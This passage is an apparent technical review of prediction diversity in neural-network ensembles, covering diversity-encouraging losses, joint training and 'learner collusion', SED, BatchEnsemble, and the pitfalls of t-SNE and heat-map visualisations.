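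The reward for disagreement applies to every training input, but disagreement helps only on inputs that the members would otherwise get wrong. Nobody knows in advance which test inputs those will be. Abe and colleagues point out that a diversity term would have to be a perfect error detector to affect only future mistakes.

### The cost on inputs that are already right

On inputs 1–5 of the running example, all three members give the true class 0.98. Suppose training moves one of them to 0.40.

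| | All three at 0.98 | One moved to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' average log loss | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Jensen gap | 0 | 0.08 |
| Ensemble's log loss | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The increase in diversity offsets only about a quarter of the members' extra loss. The ensemble still predicts the right label, but its log loss is 12 times as high as before.

The same change helps on input 7, where all three members give the true class a probability of 0.01. Moving one of them to 0.40 lowers the ensemble's log loss by 2.64, from 4.61 to 1.97, whereas the change raises the loss by 0.22 on each input that was already right. It therefore lowers the average log loss only if more than about one in 13 of the affected inputs are like input 7. Even then it doesn't improve accuracy, because the ensemble's label on input 7 is still wrong.

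With the Jensen gap and a $\beta$ of at most 1, dissent from a unanimous, fully confident right answer never lowers the training loss. The gap only reduces the penalty for dissent. If one member gives the true class 0.01 while the other two give it 0.98, that member's dissent adds 1.53 to the loss under independent training but only 0.40 under joint training. Training then corrects a wrong member less strongly when the others are right.

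Other diversity terms can directly reward such dissent. When the term is Jensen-Shannon disagreement and all three members of an ensemble are certain and correct, making one member slightly less certain lowers the training loss if $\beta$ is above $1/\ln 3\approx0.91$.

### Small networks gain and large networks lose

In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles to find out how these costs and benefits balance. They used four image datasets and mostly four members per ensemble. The small networks were ResNet 8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet 18, VGG 11, WideResNet and DenseNet. They tried four diversity terms:

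- the Jensen gap
- a scaled variance of the true-class probability
- Jensen-Shannon disagreement among all members
- the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each member and the average of the others

Encouraging diversity improved accuracy in 73% of 86 small-network ensembles. It reduced accuracy in 61% of 134 large-network ensembles and made no clear difference in another 29%. A change counted as an improvement or a reduction if it exceeded two standard errors of an ordinary ensemble's accuracy.

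| Diversity term | Small networks: helped | Small networks: hurt | Large networks: helped | Large networks: hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen gap | 17 of 23 | 0 of 23 | 3 of 34 | 23 of 34 |
| Variance of true-class probability | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Jensen-Shannon, all members | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 34 | 17 of 34 |
| Jensen-Shannon, one against the rest | 10 of 23 | 11 of 23 | 1 of 31 | 18 of 31 |

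(The paper's own summaries differ slightly. An appendix counts 66 of 85 small-network ensembles as helped.)

These shares depend on which strengths the researchers tried, so they aren't the odds for a new ensemble. But every term hurt large networks much more often than it helped them, so one badly designed term is unlikely to explain the result.

On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet 18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy with ordinary training. With the Jensen gap as the diversity term, accuracy fell to 71.10% at $\beta=0.5$ and to 70.16% at $\beta=0.9$, the strongest setting. Abe and colleagues could not do the repeated runs needed for error bars here, so the smaller drop may be due to chance.

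Penalising diversity showed the opposite pattern. It hurt 56% of 82 small-network ensembles, but about three quarters of the large-network ensembles did as well or better with the penalty. Abe and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduces the variance between members, much as using larger networks does, but they did not test this explanation.

### Where the added disagreement falls

Abe and colleagues measured what they call *counterfactual accuracy* to see which predictions the diversity term affects. They computed how diverse the predictions of an ensemble trained with the term were on each test input, then checked whether an ordinary ensemble, trained without it, got the same input right. If the term mainly made members disagree where they would otherwise have been wrong together, the ordinary ensemble should do badly on the inputs where the first ensemble's predictions were most diverse.

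The more strongly members were encouraged to disagree, the more often the ordinary ensemble was right on the inputs where disagreement increased. Most of the added disagreement fell on predictions that needed no correction. This is partly because errors are rare. When an ensemble is accurate, even randomly placed disagreement would mostly fall on right answers. The test therefore shows that the diversity term fails to target errors, but not that it adds disagreement preferentially to right answers.

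The same thing happened with small networks, and with random forests whose trees each use only some of the features. According to Abe and colleagues, small networks still benefit because they make fewer predictions that are both confident and right, so training for disagreement has fewer of them to damage. Large networks make many such predictions. For example, an ensemble of ResNet 50 networks gave about 55% of its ImageNet predictions a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were correct.

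Two further experiments support this explanation, the first more strongly. If the harm arises because probabilities cannot exceed 1, it should disappear when members predict unbounded numbers, because one member's overestimate can then cancel another's underestimate. When Abe and colleagues trained large networks with squared error on unbounded outputs, encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. They also tried label smoothing, which trains networks towards targets slightly below 1, making them less confident. This reduced the harm from encouraging diversity, but encouraging it more still lowered accuracy.

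### Mixing architectures

Members can also differ because they have different architectures, which needs no diversity term and doesn't have to make any member worse. Abe and colleagues compared *mixed* ensembles of four different architectures with similar performance to ensembles of four separately trained copies of one architecture. They drew on 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet, and built more than 1,400 mixed ensembles in total.

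At the same average member loss, mixed ensembles were generally more diverse and slightly better. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made very similar predictions. Choosing weaker networks because they differ more therefore means giving up the gains from using stronger ones. In random forests, by contrast, the best forest was also the most diverse.

This is an argument against choosing members by diversity alone, but not against mixing architectures when equally strong ones are available. The ImageNet comparison is also lopsided, with 427 mixed ensembles and only three that used a single architecture.

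### Errors that cancel only in training

Another problem with joint training is that it penalizes only the error of the members' average, however wrong the individual members are. Suppose the true value is 10 and two members both predict 11. If one moves up by 5 and the other down by 5, they predict 16 and 6, and their mean is still 11. The members' average squared error rises from 1 to 26, and the ambiguity rises from 0 to 25. The ensemble's squared error is still 1, so the added disagreement has not made it more accurate.

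Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this *learner collusion* in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. Independent training discourages such offsets because they increase each member's own loss. Joint training doesn't discourage them as long as they cancel. On new inputs they may no longer cancel, and the ensemble then makes errors it otherwise wouldn't.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for three signs of collusion in ensembles of small networks that predicted numbers from tabular data.

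- As $\beta$ approached 1, the diversity on test data rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error.
- Part of this diversity was a constant offset for each member. They subtracted each member's average difference from the ensemble, which leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, and this typically removed about half of the diversity at $\beta=1$.
- Members had come to depend on one another. Removing a random 20–60% of them greatly increased the error of jointly trained ensembles but had little effect at lower values of $\beta$.

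The sudden rise near $\beta=1$ has a mathematical explanation. For squared error, the training loss is equivalent to training each member on an adjusted target,

$$\tilde y=y-\alpha(\bar f-y),\qquad \beta=1-\frac{1}{(1+\alpha)^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value and $\bar f$ is the ensemble's prediction. If the truth is 10 and the ensemble predicts 11, then at $\beta=0.75$ each member's target is 9, which compensates for the ensemble's error once. At $\beta=0.99$ the target is 1. Joint training is the limit in which the adjustment becomes infinitely large.

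Image classifiers also did worse with joint training. Jeffares and colleagues compared it with independent training for eight architectures on ImageNet, and independent training was more accurate every time, by 4 to 14 percentage points. Five ResNet 18 networks, for example, reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained jointly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training also produced a larger gap between training loss and test loss.

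The evidence for offsets that look deliberate is strongest in regression, where they are easy to isolate. It is less certain how much of the accuracy loss on ImageNet comes from the same mechanism. Partly encouraging disagreement was much less harmful than full joint training. Ensembles of small convolutional networks had their lowest log loss at intermediate values of $\beta$, which fits the finding by Abe and colleagues that small networks can benefit from it.

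#### A case where joint training works

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) dispute the collusion explanation in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*. Their network identifies speech sounds from recordings of a listener's brain activity. Each recording is very noisy, so the system combines many recordings of the same sound. They averaged the logits from these recordings during training and applied the loss only to the average, as joint training does.

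With 100 recordings per sound, the method that averages logits reached a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over classes) of 64.1%. A network trained on single recordings, with its probabilities averaged afterwards, reached 11.3%. On a task with imagined digits, the second method did better, with 52.6% against 41.8%. The methods differ both in how they train and in whether they average logits or probabilities, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training.

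Özdogan and colleagues correctly argue that offsetting errors bring no advantage even on the training data, since any increase in diversity at a fixed joint loss raises the members' average loss by the same amount. But collusion can occur without an advantage, as long as the joint loss is the same whether the members are accurate or their errors cancel.

Their success is also a weak counterexample for deep ensembles, because the same network processes every recording. It can't give one "member" a constant upward offset and another a downward one, which is the simplest form of collusion. The result does show that training on an average can produce diversity that carries over to new data, though this may depend on how free the members are to specialise.

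### Directing disagreement at selected inputs

If the main problem is that diversity terms affect too many right answers, it may be better to encourage disagreement only on certain inputs. For their novelty detectors, for example, Țifrea and colleagues encouraged it on unlabelled images unlike the training data, where disagreement doesn't conflict with known labels.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, avoid the need for such images by using hard examples from the ordinary training set. (OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) Their method, SED, adapts an earlier one called A2D. For two members, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities they give to the class that the first member predicts. The disagreement loss is

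$$-\ln\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]$$

If both probabilities are 0.98, the loss is 3.24. If the second member gives the class only 0.01, the loss is 0.03.

SED multiplies this loss by a weight for each training input:

$$\text{weight}=\frac{\text{ensemble's log loss on the input}}{(\text{average ensemble log loss in the batch})^2}$$

The numerator encourages disagreement mainly on inputs that the ensemble currently gets wrong. In the running example, input 7 would have about 230 times the weight of input 1. The denominator keeps the weights low early in training, when the ensemble's losses are high everywhere and are a poor guide to which inputs are hard. To save computation, SED compares only one random pair of members per batch.

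Rubinstein and colleagues started from a large pretrained image network and trained only its last two layers for each member. The table gives the accuracy of the combined predictions.

| Test images | Ordinary, 5 members | SED, 5 members | Ordinary, 50 members | SED, 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 85.4% | 85.3% | 85.5% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet-A (photos that networks often misclassify) | 39.9% | 43.0% | 38.8% | 50.6% |
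| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 46.3% | 48.7% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| ImageNet-C (heavily corrupted images) | 38.6% | 40.7% | 38.5% | 39.3% |

SED clearly helps on difficult and unfamiliar images, but not on standard ones. With 50 members, it gains 12 percentage points on ImageNet-A and loses 2 on standard ImageNet. This is consistent with the explanation by Abe and colleagues. Members are wrong on most of ImageNet-A, so making them disagree more can correct many errors while putting few right answers at risk.

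Several details limit the result. The ordinary ensembles shared all but their last two layers, so they were probably less diverse than a full deep ensemble. Simply varying the training settings of 50 members raised accuracy on ImageNet-A to 42.5% without any loss on standard images. With a smaller base network, ResNet 18, SED barely changed accuracy on any of these image sets.

Using unfamiliar images for the disagreement loss was not enough by itself either. When Rubinstein and colleagues trained A2D with unlabelled images from ImageNet-R, its five-member ensemble reached 45.2% on that dataset, slightly below the ordinary ensemble.

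Disagreement can also make an ensemble better at detecting unfamiliar inputs while ruining it as a classifier. In the SED ensemble that best distinguished corrupted images from normal ones, each of the five members predicted a different label on practically every image, and the ensemble's accuracy on standard ImageNet was 1%.

### Evidence from newer models

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yunis tested diversity methods on language models, which Abe and colleagues did not study. One was negative correlation learning, an older technique that penalises members for making similar errors. Yunis tried three ways of measuring the difference between members, and none significantly changed log loss compared with an ordinary ensemble on text unlike the training data. Giving more weight to tokens that earlier members had predicted wrongly made no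 significant difference either. These results are consistent with Abe and colleagues' conclusion that diversity terms don't reliably improve ensembles, although the terms Yunis tested did no clear harm.

Yunis had more success making members learn different *features*, the patterns in an input that a network uses. In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. An ordinary network used only the digit. Yunis then trained a series of networks, blocking each new one from using the main directions in the weights of its predecessors. Later networks relied on the photograph.

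All of these networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, so their labels for that data hardly differed, even though they used different evidence. A term that rewards different predictions would have had to make some of those labels wrong. But the blocking method didn't beat ordinary ensembles on larger image networks. A related method, which makes the members' internal representations less alike, did help on those networks when Yunis tested how useful the representations were for unfamiliar images, but it didn't help language models.

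In 2026, Choi and colleagues built tabular networks whose diversity comes from the members' design and starting weights. Each member has its own loss, with no reward for disagreement. On a dataset of simulated particle collisions, the settings that produced the most diversity raised label disagreement from about 1% to 14–17%. No setting consistently performed best across datasets, so the amount of diversity that helps has to be found separately for each task.

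## What pictures of predictions show and hide

Researchers often use a picture to show how diverse an ensemble is, usually a map on which each model is a point and similar models lie close together. The best-known maps come from Fort and colleagues, who wanted to know why deep ensembles work better than methods that sample many networks near a single trained one.

They trained networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also saved checkpoints, which are copies of a network at successive points in its training. They made each map in three steps:

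1. Run every saved network on the same images and record its probabilities for all classes.
2. Join each network's probabilities into one long vector. With ten classes, 10,000 images give a vector of 100,000 numbers.
3. Place the vectors as points on a plane with t-SNE, a method for drawing data that has too many dimensions to plot directly.

One map shows checkpoints of the smallest network from three training runs, each with its own random starting weights. Each run's checkpoints cluster together, far from those of the other two. Another map adds networks sampled around each trained network, for example by shifting its weights in random directions or switching off random units. These samples stay close to the run they came from. Fort and colleagues concluded that training from different starting weights leads to different solutions, while sampling around one network only produces variations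 on the same solution.

### The measurements behind the map

Fort and colleagues also measured the differences directly and plotted them as heat maps, grids in which colour shows the disagreement rate for each pair of networks. Checkpoints from one run mostly agreed, while final networks from different runs disagreed much more. All pairs of final networks disagreed at about the same rate.

Their diversity-accuracy plots measure diversity with the error-adjusted disagreement described earlier, taken relative to a reference network. Networks sampled around the reference mostly gained diversity by losing accuracy. Independently trained networks had a better combination of the two, and their advantage was clearer on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

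The plots have two dashed guide lines. The upper one is the rate for independent errors. The lower one describes a network that copies the reference's labels but switches each to a random other class with probability $p$, which is then also the disagreement rate. If the reference has accuracy $a^*$ and the copy has accuracy $a$, then

$$p=\frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}$$

With ten classes, an 80%-accurate copy of a 90%-accurate reference disagrees with it on 11.25% of inputs. Dividing this disagreement by the copy's error rate gives 0.56, compared with 1.39 for independent errors. Networks can fall below the lower line, because an 80%-accurate network that repeats all of the reference's errors could disagree with it on only 10% of inputs.

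A modified version of this model, in which wrong labels are much more likely to change than right ones, fit samples around a CIFAR-100 network. In the best fit, when 1% of the right labels change, about 36% of the wrong ones do. If that fit is right, much of the samples' disagreement is between two wrong labels, which still counts as diversity in the plot.

Fort and colleagues also ran networks trained on CIFAR-10 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that belong to none of the ten classes. Jensen-Shannon disagreement among five networks was 0.384 for independent runs and 0.153 for networks from a single run. For samples around one network, it ranged from 0.034 to 0.155, depending on the method. (The printed formula adds up the members' divergences instead of averaging them. If the values follow that formula, they have to be divided by five to match the scale used here, but the ratio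 between them stays the same.)

The heat maps, the diversity-accuracy plots and the SVHN figures all show that networks from independent runs differ more than networks from a single run, so this main conclusion doesn't depend on the t-SNE map. Only the map suggests compact clusters with empty space between them, and t-SNE can create that impression from data with very little separation.

### How t-SNE places points

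The method comes from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It first turns the distances between the original vectors into similarities. If $\delta_{ij}$ is the distance between vectors $i$ and $j$, the similarity of $j$ to $i$ is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\delta_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\delta_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The user sets a *perplexity*, typically 5 to 50, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. The algorithm adjusts each point's width $\sigma_i$ to match it, then averages the similarities in the two directions to get one similarity $p_{ij}$ per pair.

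On the plane, the similarity $q_{ij}$ of two points is proportional to $1/(1+r_{ij}^2)$, where $r_{ij}$ is the distance between them. From an initial arrangement, the algorithm moves the points step by step to reduce the KL divergence of the $p_{ij}$ from the $q_{ij}$. This divergence penalises drawing close neighbours far apart, but only slightly penalises drawing distant points close together. The formula for $q_{ij}$ falls off slowly with distance, so t-SNE can draw moderate distances as much larger ones. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this formula to let gaps form between natural clusters instead of crowding all the points into the middle.

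A t-SNE map mainly shows which points are neighbours. Checkpoints from one run are almost guaranteed to be neighbours, because each one continues from the weights of the one before. They would probably form their own group even if the finished networks of different runs disagreed on very few inputs.

The formula for $p_{j|i}$ also shows why the gaps are hard to interpret, since two kinds of change to the distances leave the map the same. If every distance doubles, the widths double too and the similarities stay the same. If every *squared* distance grows by the same amount $c$, the numerator and each term of the denominator shrink by the same factor, $\exp(-c/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels.

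Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use the second property to show how little a clustered map reveals. They measure clustering by the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means well-separated clusters, and 0 means almost no separation. They prove that for any dataset, there is another with the same t-SNE maps but a silhouette score as close to 0 as one likes. They built such a dataset from measurements of 2,638 single cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's. The new dataset keeps the order of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbours, but the distances differ far less.

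Earlier work, which Bergam and colleagues cite, proved that sufficiently well-separated clusters in the data also appear as clusters on a t-SNE map. But a clustered map doesn't show how well separated the clusters were in the data.

### What the distance between two networks measures

The distance between two joined vectors pools all inputs into one number, even before t-SNE changes the distances. Suppose two networks predict the same probabilities except on ten images, where each is certain of a different class. Each of these images adds $1^2+1^2=2$ to the squared distance, so the distance is $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. Now suppose two other networks differ slightly on all 10,000 images, with about 0.032 of the probability moved from one class to another on each image. The squared distance is $10{,}000\times2\times0.032^2$, again about 20, although these two networks may predict the same label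 for every image.

In the running example, A and B are 0.35 apart, and C is 1.87 from each of them. Inputs 6 and 8 contribute equally to C's squared distance from A and together account for 95% of it, but averaging corrects the label on input 6 and not on input 8. The distance can't reflect this difference because it is calculated without the correct labels.

These distances do have one exact use. The Brier-score gain from averaging probabilities is a variance, as shown earlier, and a variance can also be written in terms of squared differences between pairs. For $M$ members and $N$ inputs, the mean gain is

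$$\frac{1}{NM^2}\sum_{i<j}\delta_{ij}^2$$

For A, B and C, this gives a gain of 0.079. Adding the same amount to every squared distance raises the gain but leaves the t-SNE map unchanged, so two ensembles can have identical maps and gain very different amounts from averaging. The table of distances is more informative than the map, and anyone drawing the map has already computed it.

### Independent members do not fit on a plane

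On a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. Fort and colleagues drew three runs, so their map could in principle show the runs as equally far apart. Their heat maps suggest that independent members are nearly equidistant, but on a two-dimensional map of five or ten members, some pairs have to appear closer than others, even if no pair is more alike.

Li and Mossel (2026) showed in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that if more than three points are equidistant, the arrangement with the lowest possible t-SNE loss puts all of them on the same spot. Every $q_{ij}$ is then equal, as every $p_{ij}$ already is, so the loss is zero.

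They prove the same result for any set of more than three points if the perplexity is at least the number of points minus one. Small ensembles can easily meet this condition. If someone maps five members with a perplexity of 30, the widths $\sigma_i$ grow without limit and all similarities become equal, whatever the members predict. Software may stop before it reaches the best arrangement and still draw five separate points, but their positions would then come from the starting arrangement, not the predictions.

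For larger sets, Li and Mossel show that the best t-SNE map of many random points on a high-dimensional sphere squeezes nearly all of them into a tiny region. This result assumes the same width for every point, which ordinary t-SNE doesn't use, and it describes the best possible map, which the algorithm may not find. They also show that any method of drawing such points on a plane puts almost every point very close to some other point that was originally far away.

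Nearly equidistant points also make t-SNE unstable. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 exactly equidistant points and changed the distances by at most 1%. Different changes produced completely different maps. They also proved that every map t-SNE can produce, even one with perfectly separated clusters, can come from points arbitrarily close to equidistant. They chose the changes deliberately, so random differences between members won't usually produce such extreme pictures. But a striking arrangement of independent members may reflect very small differences in distance.

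Adding a single point can also change a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points that formed two clear clusters on a map and added one at their overall mean. In high dimensions, this point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the map. This is a reason to be cautious about adding the ensemble's averaged prediction to a map of its members. If five members are equidistant, their average is 0.63 times as far from each member as the members are from one another, so it is every member's nearest neighbour.

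The opposite problem is that t-SNE can hide a member that really is unusual, perhaps because its training failed. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can't draw an outlier much further from the other points than about 3.3 times the width they span, however extreme the outlier is. In practice the gap was usually far smaller, and t-SNE sometimes drew the outlier among the other points. In data on financial transactions, it mixed most of the fraudulent users with the ordinary ones, while principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions where it varies most, kept them mostly apart.

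#### Maps that report how much they lose

Some other methods try to preserve the distances between points. *Understanding the Role of Functional Diversity in Weight-Ensembling with Ingredient Selection* (2024) uses multidimensional scaling, which places points so that distances on the map match the measured ones, or at least follow the same order. The map shows all the pairs at once, whereas an average disagreement rate reduces them to a single number.

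PCA maps can't fit equidistant members on a plane either, but we can calculate how much variance they lose. $M$ equidistant points vary equally in $M-1$ perpendicular directions, and a flat map keeps two of them. It therefore shows $2/(M-1)$ of the variance, which is 50% for five members and 22% for ten. If the caption gives this share, readers can tell how much the picture leaves out.

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) used a relative of PCA to map about 150,000 checkpoints from 2,296 training configurations on CIFAR-10. Three dimensions preserved 76% of the structure of the distances. Networks with different architectures, training methods and starting weights all moved along the same thin, curved surface, unlike the islands in Fort and colleagues' picture. Architecture visibly affected their paths,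 but other factors hardly did.

The two pictures may be compatible. Mao and colleagues compared predictions on the *training* images, where most networks end up giving nearly the same correct answers. The largest distances in their data are probably between untrained and trained networks. Differences between trained networks look small on that scale, even if an ensemble benefits from those differences on new images.

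### The same kind of networks as islands or as one cluster

Zaidi, Zela and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift*, used t-SNE maps to argue for combining different architectures in one ensemble. They picked five architectures at random, trained each from 20 random starts on CIFAR-10, and mapped the 100 networks by their test predictions. The networks clustered by architecture.

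Networks that differ only in their random start look like one cluster on this map, but like separate islands on the map of Fort and colleagues. The main reason is presumably that the maps include different networks. Two independent runs are far apart compared with checkpoints of a single run, which Fort and colleagues plot, but close compared with networks of another architecture, which this map includes. Neither map shows whether the networks differ enough to make a good ensemble.

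Another map by Zaidi and colleagues compares two ensembles of 30 networks, one with a single architecture and one with varied architectures. The varied ensemble looks more spread out, and their measurements confirm this, with a disagreement of 94.6% against 76.7% for the other. The paper divides disagreement by the members' average error rate, so these figures are not shares of inputs. If the members were wrong on 12% of images, they would disagree with each other on about 11.4% of images in the varied ensemble and 9.2% in the other. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 22%.

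The paper's measurements for ensembles of ten also show that the contrast in the map isn't general:

| Ensemble on CIFAR-10 | Disagreement divided by error | Members' average log loss | Ensemble's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One architecture, chosen by random search | 0.82 | 0.44 | 10.8% |
| One architecture (AmoebaNet) | 0.95 | 0.55 | 9.7% |
| One architecture (DARTS) | 0.93 | 0.51 | 10.0% |
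| Varied architectures, random search | 0.95 | 0.49 | 9.4% |
| Varied architectures, evolutionary search | 0.94 | 0.49 | 9.4% |

Ten copies of AmoebaNet trained from different initializations disagreed as much as the varied ensembles did. The varied ensembles still made fewer errors, perhaps because their members had a lower average loss. A map of predictions doesn't show how good the members are.

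Zaidi and colleagues also report the *oracle loss*, the log loss from picking the best member for each input. It is 0.67 in the running example, compared with 0.83 for probability averaging and 1.13 for the average member. A low oracle loss shows that at least one member does well on most inputs, but achieving it requires knowing the labels.

### Colour scales and easy inputs

A heat map of disagreement rates avoids t-SNE's distortions, but its colours depend on the scale. Plotting software often stretches the colours over the range of the data, so a map of rates between 1% and 2% can look like a map of rates between 10% and 20%. In the running example, if the palest colour stands for 10%, the disagreement rate between A and B, those two networks look identical. The diagonal adds to the contrast because every network agrees perfectly with itself.

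The scale works better if it starts at zero and ends at the disagreement rate that independent errors would produce, with the number printed in each cell. Networks of very different accuracy need different scales, because independent errors would produce a disagreement rate of about 58% for the 64%-accurate network of Fort and colleagues, but only 19% for their 90%-accurate one.

Easy inputs obscure the others in plots that show every input. When ten members are each 95% accurate, most of 10,000 test images will usually be ones that every member gets right. Thousands of points then pile up in one corner of a scatter plot, and one bar of a histogram is far taller than the rest. The few hundred inputs where averaging could help or hurt become nearly invisible. A separate panel showing only the inputs that at least one member gets wrong solves this, as long as the caption gives the number of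 inputs left out.

Showing only interesting inputs can be just as misleading. *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) plots individual members' predictions on CIFAR-10 images chosen at random from those on which a single network was confidently wrong and the ensemble was right. The plots show how averaging can correct a confident error, but not how often it does, because the selection excludes every image on which the ensemble is also wrong or turns a right answer into a wrong one.

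### How diverse is a BatchEnsemble?

BatchEnsemble is a method for getting several members at little more than the cost of one network. The members share a large weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and member $i$ multiplies it entry by entry with a simple matrix of its own, built from two short vectors:

$$W_i=W\circ(r_is_i^{\top})$$

With four members, this added about 10% to the number of weights, whereas a deep ensemble of four has four times as many weights as a single network.

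Wen and colleagues used the diversity-accuracy plot of Fort and colleagues to test whether BatchEnsemble's similar members still differ in their predictions. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, BatchEnsemble was less diverse than separately trained networks but more diverse than networks sampled with dropout. With half of the training data or less, it was about as diverse as separately trained networks.

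*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, January 2026) reports a very different result. Jensen-Shannon disagreement on CIFAR-10 was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for a deep ensemble. On SVHN the values were 0.010 and 0.277. In small networks trained on MNIST, BatchEnsemble's members hardly ever predicted different labels, even on blurred or otherwise altered digits and on pictures of clothing.

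The studies used four members each, but otherwise differed in many ways:

| | Wen and colleagues | Zamyatin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network for CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, four times the usual width | ResNet-18 |
| Passes through the training data | 375 | 75 |
| Images each member trains on | a quarter of each batch | all of them |
| Starting values of $r_i$ and $s_i$ | random signs | random values around 1 |
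| Accuracy of a single network | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Accuracy of BatchEnsemble | 95.9% | 93.8% |
| Accuracy of separate networks, averaged | 96.3% | 95.2% |

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the discrepancy largely to the bigger networks and longer training in the earlier study. The starting values may also matter. With random signs, any two members begin with opposite signs on about half of their weights, while with values around 1 they start out much more alike. Training members on different images should also help keep them different. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, and Zamyatin and colleagues list a test in the original settings as future work.

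Other measurements of BatchEnsemble's diversity vary just as much. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020) found BatchEnsemble more diverse than a network with several output layers, but its members' predictions were still clearly correlated. In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020), which used small networks, BatchEnsemble was typically at least as diverse as a deep ensemble. The result in the 2020 plot may therefore be correct but not hold for other networks and training methods. Anyone using BatchEnsemble needs to measure how much their own members disagree, which takes a few lines of code.

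### Two plots that keep the inputs separate

Maps and heat maps of members average over the inputs. A simple alternative is a histogram of how many members are wrong on each input. For the running example, it looks like this:

| Members that are wrong | Inputs | Number of inputs | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–5 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 6, 10 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 2.2 |
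| 3 | 7, 9 | 2 | 0.4 |

The last column uses the members' actual error rates of 30%, 30% and 40%. More inputs fall at both ends, and fewer in the middle, than independent errors would produce, so the members tend to be right or wrong together. The bar at the far end matters most for shared errors, because a majority vote can't correct any of the inputs in it.

The histogram also shows differences that pairwise measures miss. In the earlier example, two ensembles had equal pairwise measures but vote error rates of 10% and 30%. The first ensemble's histogram has three inputs with one error and one input with three errors, while the second's has three inputs with two errors each.

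A plain histogram still puts inputs 7 and 9 in the same bar, although only input 7 is a shared confident error. Dividing each bar by colour separates them. For example, one colour can show inputs where at least two members confidently give the same wrong label, and another can show all other inputs.

To show the probabilities, one can draw a scatter plot of two members' true-class probabilities, with one point per input. With A on the horizontal axis and C on the vertical axis, the running example has these points:

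| Input | A, C | Position | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.98, 0.98 | top right | both confidently right |
| 6 | 0.90, 0.01 | bottom right | A can repair C's error |
| 7 | 0.01, 0.01 | bottom left | shared confident error |
| 8 | 0.01, 0.90 | top left | C can repair A's error |
| 9 | 0.30, 0.30 | on the diagonal | both unsure |
| 10 | 0.55, 0.40 | near the diagonal | small difference |

For two members, this plot contains everything needed to work out the gain in log loss from averaging their probabilities. If $x$ and $y$ are the two true-class probabilities, the Jensen gap simplifies to

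$$\ln\cosh\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{x}{y}\right)$$

With logarithmic axes, all points at the same distance from the diagonal have the same gain, so readers can read the gain off the plot. Inputs 6 and 8 each gain 1.57 from averaging A and C, while inputs on the diagonal gain nothing. Logarithmic axes also spread out the very low probabilities, which ordinary axes squash together near zero.

The plot can also hide disagreement. A and B have the same true-class probability on every input, so all the points in their scatter plot lie on the diagonal, even though the two members predict different labels on input 9. Readers also can't tell whether a predicted label is right when the true-class probability is below one half. Colouring each input by whether the ensemble gets it right adds this information.

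With more than two members, we can draw one plot for each member, with its predictions on the horizontal axis and the average of the others' predictions on the vertical axis. That member's worst errors all lie along the left edge, with those the others could correct near the top and those they share near the bottom. These plots are a graphical version of the audit described earlier.

Neither plot shows whether the same member dissents each time. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) points out that summaries of each input usually discard which member made which prediction. It instead treats the full list of members' predictions on an input as one object, so two inputs are related if the same members depart from the ensemble in the same direction. In the running example, only C dissents on inputs 6, 8 and 10. A grid with one row per input and one column per member makes such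 a pattern easy to see, especially if it leaves out inputs that every member gets right.
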